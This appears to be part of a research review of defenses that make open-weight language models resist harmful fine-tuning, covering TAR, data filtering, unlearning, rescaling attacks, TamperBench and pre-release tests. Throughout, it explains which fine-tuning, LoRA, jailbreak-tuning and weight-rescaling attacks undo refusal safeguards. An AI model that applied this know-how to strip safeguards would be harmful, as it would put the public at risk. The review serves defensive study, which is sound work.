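For biosecurity, TAR trained only against simulated attackers that updated every weight, and its resistance to LoRA varied. In a public online exchange, one person called this potentially devastating for TAR's purpose because, in their view, practically everyone who fine-tunes open models uses LoRA. The other disagreed because TAR can train against a set of fine-tuning methods, and they expected that adding LoRA to the set would work. But they conceded it was not reassuring that resistance to full fine-tuning did not carry over to LoRA.

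Similar repairs fixed one of TAR's other weaknesses but not the vulnerability of IMMA and CLAMP to higher learning rates. The concession about carry-over matters more than whether this repair would work, because a defender cannot add an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

### What each added attacker costs

Adding one more fine-tuning attacker takes a moderate amount of compute. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity version for 750 rounds against six attackers, or about 125 rounds per attacker if each was drawn equally often. At 64 simulated updates per round, giving a seventh attacker the same share would add 8,000 updates. In the PATCHER experiments, ordinary safety training took 1 hour, PATCHER 2.25 hours and TAR 2.5 hours. Compared with ordinary training, PATCHER needed about a quarter more memory and TAR needed twice as much. A parallel version of PATCHER cut its time to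 1.55 hours by using more GPUs.

The number of combinations is a bigger problem. Five learning rates, four optimizers, three objectives and three choices of trainable parameters give 180 possible attacks, not counting any that replace layers or transplant weights. A defender can simulate only a sample of them and has to hope that the rest behave similarly.

Defending against different attacks can also require incompatible changes. In the toy model for PATCHER, an attack that moves the weight by −0.6 leads the defender to raise it from 1 to 1.3. If training also includes an attack that moves it by +0.6, and counts both attacks equally, the defender does best to leave the weight at 1 and gains nothing against either attack. A large network may avoid this conflict by becoming insensitive in both directions, but that could make it harder to teach the network anything new.

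Reported losses of usefulness vary widely. Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote reduced performance on standard capability tests by less than 0.5%. Using IMMA to protect an image generator against relearning one type of object cut its average accuracy on nine others from 70.6% to 49.3%. With PATCHER, the model sometimes produced incoherent text when the designers trained only on the attacked weights (α = 1). Each of these defenses simulated one kind of attacker, so the results do not show how the loss would grow with each additional kind.

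### A fair test of generalization

The defenders themselves chose TAR's 26 attackers, PATCHER's variations and AntiDote's 52 attacks. PATCHER deserves credit for publishing attacks that beat its own method, but people who know what a defense was trained on may still overlook the attacks that its training left out.

In a stronger test, the defender would state which family of procedures the defense was trained against and what resources the attacker is assumed to have, then give the finished weights to an outside team. The team would attack with kinds of procedure that the training had left out. For a defense trained on full fine-tuning and LoRA, a new learning rate would not count as a new kind, but resetting layers, rewriting the network, searching without gradients or transplanting weights would. The team would also run each attack on the undefended model, discard any attacked model that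 had lost its general abilities, and report the successful attack that used the fewest resources.

The outside team should also include adaptive attacks, because a random sample can miss the attack that needs the fewest resources. If the team draws 26 procedures at random from a large pool and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of the pool would succeed. If 10% of the pool would succeed, an attacker who tries 20 procedures at random has an 88% chance of finding one that works.

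## Defenses that remove knowledge instead of obstructing training

Most of the defenses described so far try to make harmful training slow, unstable or destructive, so each depends on how the attacker trains. Another approach is to release a model that never had the dangerous knowledge or has truly lost it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, argues for this in its article *Deep Ignorance*. It says that refusal training and input filters only suppress knowledge, and that suppression could plausibly work only when users access the model through a service the developer monitors.

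If the knowledge really is absent, the protection holds against every attack procedure. Suppose nobody can guess the answer to a certain yes-or-no question, and neither the released weights nor the attacker's data contain any information about it. Gradient descent, random search and layer resets all compute new weights from the old weights, the data and some random numbers. None of these depends on the answer, so the attacked model will be right only half the time on such questions, whichever procedure the attacker picks and however long it runs. (If the attacker copies weights or outputs from another model, that model counts as part of the data.)

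Removing knowledge from a model offers a broader guarantee than any defense that obstructs training, but the guarantee holds only if the knowledge is missing from the weights and the attacker cannot supply it.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the relevant documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, producing a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the weak version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept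 those it rated harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues had to revise the WMDP biology test, because many of its answers can be guessed from the options. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

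| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores about 25% on both biology tests. The filtered models score close to that when they rate each answer separately but higher on multiple choice, so they have kept either some knowledge or some skill at spotting likely options. The blocklist flagged 98% of the hazardous papers in a test set, but the same facts can appear in news articles or lecture notes that use fewer technical terms.

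### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on research papers about hazardous biology, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains LoRA additions that scramble the model's activations on hazardous text. Before any attack, it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple choice. Under attack, the filtered models held up better in all but one test. O'Brien and colleagues put the filtered models' advantage over such post-training defenses at more than tenfold, since earlier defenses had failed within a few hundred training steps.

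The most informative comparison used fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which could hardly teach a model hazardous biology. Circuit Breaking's protection still disappeared quickly, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. The filtered models' biology scores did not change.

The attack that trained on research papers was long compared with earlier tests, but it took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. That is roughly 0.2% of the compute needed to pretrain one of these models, which takes about 15,600 GPU-hours at the speeds O'Brien and colleagues report. They acknowledge that this is not a large amount of compute, and they expect other kinds of attack to recover more knowledge than theirs did.

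Filtering seems to work only against harms that depend on specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two smaller models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it complied more often with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, and can learn them only from a small share of documents, whereas being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A developer who filters the data therefore still needs refusal safeguards, despite their weaknesses.

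Teaching the model false information did not help either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors and added the results to the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped them spot likely answers.

### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires training a new model, which is expensive, so developers would like to get the same result by unlearning. In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods by retraining models on some of the forgotten facts to recover others, and found that the methods of the time fell far short of that goal. Even when they made one method so strong that accuracy on unrelated material dropped to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten facts.

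They also checked that their test could find knowledge that had been hidden one fact at a time. They taught a model made-up birthdays by training the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But the test can miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network. It also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't be split into independent facts.

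Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, so they could compare unlearned models with one that had never seen the forgotten data. They made a classifier unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Several methods lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, about the same as the retrained model's. Then, acting as the attacker, they fine-tuned both kinds of model on only the remaining pictures. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at about 50%. Since the fine-tuning included none of the forgotten pictures, their influence must have survived in the unlearned models' weights. Adding TAR, which they adapted from language models, gave no further protection.

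The methods that best resisted relearning had moved the weights farthest from their original values. So Siddiqui and colleagues tried adding noise to all the weights and repairing the damage by fine-tuning, similar to UNDO, which repairs it by distillation. They also tried directly rewarding distance from the original weights. Both methods made relearning much harder, but the most resistant models were also the least accurate on new pictures.

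The distance the weights move is not enough to show that knowledge has been removed. In the earlier toy model with output abx, rewriting (1, 1) as (10, 0.1) moves the weights by about 9 and leaves the ability intact. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) raises the related objection that a large change may mostly affect weights used for abilities the developer wants to keep, while a small change may affect exactly the weights that the forgotten knowledge needs. It proposes a score that accounts for which weights changed. Such a score may predict the results of familiar attacks, but it still describes only the released weights.

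Unlearning has improved since 2024. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step called MCU to an existing method and repeats Deeb and Roger's attack. When the versions with and without MCU had unlearned the material to the same degree at release, the attack recovered less from the one with MCU on both datasets tested. Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh student, described earlier, came closer still to a model that had never learned the material.

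### Why zero information allows recovery in one step

Deeb and Roger define complete removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If Y is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds, H(Y) is 1 bit. The mutual information between Y and Z is then 1 bit if Z always reveals the answer, about 0.53 bits if Z is a guess that is right 90% of the time for either answer, and zero if Z is unrelated to Y.

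In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that zero mutual information between Y and Z at release does not guarantee slow recovery. For filtering, Y is the hazardous dataset and Z is the released weights. For unlearning, Y is the correct answer and Z is what the model computes from its input.

The proof needs only the earlier toy model, with b fixed at 1 so that its output abx becomes ax. When a = 0, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer, but one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 makes the model always right. To extend the proof to filtering, Rosati and colleagues add a second weight for a harmless task and train only that weight. The released weights are then independent of the hazardous data, but the same single step restores the harmful ability. A certificate based only on zero information therefore cannot guarantee that an attack needs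 more than one update if the attack family includes this step.

Mutual information can also change greatly without affecting recovery. At a = 0.001, the sign of the output always gives the answer, so the mutual information is a full bit, but recovery still takes one step.

Information can also remain in a model after training makes an ability fade. The one-weight model from the first example again starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. One harmful example, whose answer y is 1 or −1, moves the weight to 0.1y. Twenty harmless examples with the answer 0 then shrink it to about 0.012y. y can still be read from the weight's sign, but bringing the loss on the harmful example below 0.05 takes 11 steps, as many as for a weight never trained on that example.

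This is consistent with the guarantee for facts that nobody can guess. In the model with output ax, the missing knowledge is a single rule, and any training example reveals it. If the missing knowledge were 1,000 unrelated facts, examples of 700 of them would not reveal the other 300. Zero information therefore limits what the model can know beyond what the attacker teaches it, but it is a poor guide to how fast the model learns what it is taught. Real hazardous knowledge includes both facts and general skills, and a filtered model keeps much of the ordinary biology that makes new facts easier to learn.

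Function-preserving rewriting weakens such certificates further, because it can speed up training without changing the information.

### Rescaling the filtered and unfiltered models

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. As they had with BERT-Tiny, they rescaled the attention layers' queries and keys, which left each model's outputs unchanged. Then they fine-tuned all the weights on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, using each question at most once, and tested the models on 100 other questions. The table gives averages over three runs that differed only in the order of the training questions. The last column is a median.

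| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to train fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance. It also made the unfiltered model recover more slowly than the filtered one. A difference in recovery speed between two models is therefore weak evidence about what knowledge each contains.

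On the held-out questions, rescaling closed about three fifths of the filtered model's original 14.7-point gap, leaving it 6 points behind. These questions matter because a model can do well on questions whose answers it has just seen without knowing much else about the subject. The remaining gap is what one would expect if filtering had removed facts that the training questions did not supply. This result does not support a stronger claim in Rosati and colleagues' introduction, which calls the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artifact of how the weights are written and suggests that filtering may have little or no effect once evaluators allow for this.

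The remaining gap of 6 questions out of 100 is also too uncertain to prove that filtering works. Judging by the spread between runs, its standard error is about 4 points, so the true gap could be zero or twice as large. The filtered model gained 8.7 points from rescaling, with a standard error of nearly 5 points, so three runs are too few to measure precisely how much rescaling helps.

The comparison also favors the filtered model, because Rosati and colleagues sped it up but only slowed down the unfiltered one. An attacker would use the fastest version of each, so the gap might widen again if rescaling can also speed up the unfiltered model.

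Another weakness of the held-out questions is that they come from the full WMDP set, including the questions O'Brien and colleagues dropped. The three models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55% on that set. Those models were more capable and could use their knowledge of biology to judge the options, but the filtered model's score of 54.0% is still poor evidence that it had acquired hazardous knowledge.

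The original claim was about 10,000 training steps on research papers, so 293 updates on multiple-choice questions can't refute it. A better test would rescale each model to train as fast as possible, repeat the long attack on both, and score them on questions that can't be answered using shortcuts.

In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues conclude more cautiously that their results rule out information removal as the sole basis for a certificate, and that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. Their proof and experiments support this conclusion well.

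The *Deep Ignorance* researchers had asked for such tests before the rescaling results came out. On the download page for their unfiltered model, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, they wrote that they hoped others would look for situations in which filtering resists tampering less well than their experiments suggest.

### What the attacker has to supply

Whether filtering limits the reachable set depends on the data in the attack family. If those data lack the filtered facts, the set shrinks, and no optimizer, rewriting or amount of compute can enlarge it again. If the facts were still in the model but hidden, the right procedure might recover all of them.

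An attacker who can use any data can still train a model that knows all the facts. Filtering only changes the model the attacker starts from, so the attacker has to obtain the missing data and train on it. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this training takes much longer than undoing a post-training defense, at least with ordinary fine-tuning.

They expect data to become the main obstacle for attackers. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that a good set of training documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Dangerous material may be harder to collect than the relatively harmless material WMDP uses as a substitute. But they also say that nobody knows how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm a model can do after training on it. Only one attacker may need to do this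 work, since that attacker can then share the dataset or the finished model. And if a capable unfiltered model is public, an attacker can have it write the missing documents, or use it directly.

Often the attacker doesn't need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each one. The models did well because filtering had not affected their ability to read. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

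O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so when the task requires combining results from hundreds of papers, where a capable model could save a lot of expert work. Filtering therefore protects less against the misuse of knowledge that anyone can find and put in a prompt than against the misuse of knowledge that is rarely written down.

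## What benchmarks and released models show

Most of the experiments so far tested a few defenses against attacks that one team chose, and the teams used different models, data and measures. A benchmark runs the same attacks and scoring on every model, so the results are easier to compare. Another kind of evidence comes from developers' tests before a release and from what users do with the weights afterwards.

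### Nine threats against 21 models

TamperBench (Hossain et al.) tested 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights published by each defense's designers. The five defenses were TAR, Circuit Breaking, an extension of Circuit Breaking called CRL, and two methods that simulate tampering with the model's activations during training (ReFAT and LAT).

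Two of the nine threats are accidents, in which a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Six are malicious fine-tuning attacks: full fine-tuning, LoRA, a multilingual version, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreak prompts. The ninth is the attack on embeddings mentioned earlier. The search covers 40 configurations for each pairing of model and threat, or about 7,600 runs in total.

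Each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack that brought its harmfulness above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 while lowering its MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, worst-case harmfulness was 0.86 to 0.90, and the average across the malicious attacks was 0.82 to 0.85. Because the average is so close to the maximum, an attacker doesn't need to search much for a good method.

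One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. An evaluator who ran only this form of jailbreak-tuning would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven models, though probably not by much.

In a smaller test, larger models did no better after a malicious LoRA attack. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

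### Which defended versions held up best

TAR had the best worst-case score of the five defended models, 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But TAR also removed much of the model's general ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the difference to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

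Some of TAR's lower harmfulness may reflect this loss, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies. Among the undefended Llama models, the instruction-tuned versions tended to score as more harmful than their base models after tampering. Both refused about equally often, so the instruction-tuned versions apparently scored higher because they gave better answers.

The capability limit is a tenth of the model's starting score, which for TAR's 18% is only 1.8 points. That is roughly the statistical error of a score based on the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used, so chance may have decided whether some attacks on TAR counted.

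The model defended with CRL kept its general ability, and the defense helped modestly against accidents. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the defended model's harmfulness averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The defense made no difference against malicious attacks, where both models averaged 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defenses themselves and applied each one to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models that already had safety training. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing. Harmfulness after attack still averaged at least 0.70 with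 these two defenses.

A defender could object that these defenses ran with default settings, which their designers had chosen for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues checked this for Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned each defense against a LoRA attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and then searched again for the best attack on the tuned model. Against the weak attack, tuning could help a lot:

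| Defense and model | Harmfulness after weak attack, default settings or no defense | After tuning the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Against the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defended model, tuned or not. Booster therefore protected Qwen3-8B against only a small family of attacks. An attacker could avoid this protection with the same type of attack by training for longer on more harmful data.

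TamperBench's nine threats do not include layer resets, function-preserving rewriting, gradient-free search, weight transplants or distillation. Its experiments also leave out models that resist misuse because they lack the relevant knowledge. These gaps would matter more if a defense had passed, because testing more attacks could not turn a failure into a pass.

### Whether resistance carries over

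In TamperBench, the various malicious fine-tuning attacks worked about equally well on undefended models. This gives some support to the idea that resistance to one attack reliably predicts resistance to the others, which would let an evaluator run a single test. But a defense can change how the attacks compare, so the pattern may not hold for defended models, which are the ones that matter here.

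In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue for tampering with consequential models to assess them before deployment. They found that even defenses designed to resist tampering can be undone easily, so testing only the released model can badly understate the worst case. They also published 64 models to help others study why some ways of suppressing a capability are more robust than others. Casper and colleagues cite this work, along with two other studies, as evidence that a safeguard can appear robust to some tampering threats and fail against others. They add that nobody yet understands in general which attacks an evaluator has to run and which are redundant.

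According to the same review, defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by outside teams, the best defenses held for only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because each step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. But Casper and colleagues also point out that even an attack with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

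*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that defended models are also vulnerable to changes that involve no training.

### What developers test before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals and measured how dangerous the resulting model would be, rather than trying to show that the refusals would survive. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which considered an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on compute, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

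OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in two ways. The first aimed to disable refusals, and it cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while preserving general ability. The second aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four biology benchmarks, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

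The extra training barely improved the model's performance on cybersecurity tests. The original model had never refused in these tests, so refusals had not been hiding any ability. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools.

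The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training. Their worst-case estimate, however, may be too low, because they had fairly little specialized training data, used simple tools and relied mainly on one training method, reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that further pretraining, including on the documents they had filtered out, might add more capability.

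Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. This reasoning can justify releasing a model without tamper resistance, but only while the model is tolerable with its safeguards removed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each add a little could still bring open models to dangerous levels. They expect continued safe releases to need new approaches, such as methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning.

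Few developers have published anything similar. In the August 2026 version of their review, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. There was at least one similar case by then, because Thinking Machines had released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company tested Inkling internally, gave four outside organizations early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. The two accounts may not conflict, because an earlier version of the review dates from 2025 and Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not among the most capable models at the frontier.

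Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Outsiders have less to check than with gpt-oss, because the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives only a general conclusion for the versions with suppressed refusals, which Thinking Machines used to estimate dangerous capabilities. It does give safety scores for the released model, including 98.6% on StrongREJECT (higher is safer). The model card also sensibly advises developers building products to add filters and other protections instead of relying on refusals alone, but an attacker can ignore that advice.

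Developers can also delay releasing the weights. When Thinking Machines introduced a successor in November 2026, it first offered the model only through its own fine-tuning service. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. Until then, the company could monitor what users trained and revoke access.

### Modified models in circulation

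Many people have already removed safeguards from released models and shared the results. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face had tags indicating removed safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. Many of them were still available when the article appeared in November. Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks.

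The number is only a rough measure. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count may include models whose safeguards still partly work and miss others that aren't tagged. Several entries may also be versions of the same original model.

Still, thousands of uploads are good evidence that people want such models and can make them easily. Because these models are already available, an attacker often doesn't need to know how to train one. Some of the harm from modified models is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

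The count shows what happens to ordinary refusal training after release. It does not test tamper-resistant defenses, because most of the original models had none. To learn how a defense performs in practice, a developer could release a popular model with the defense built in and record how long it takes before someone publishes a harmful version that is still capable. The result would be most informative when compared with that of a similar undefended model released at the same time, since a model may keep its safeguards simply because few people try to modify it.
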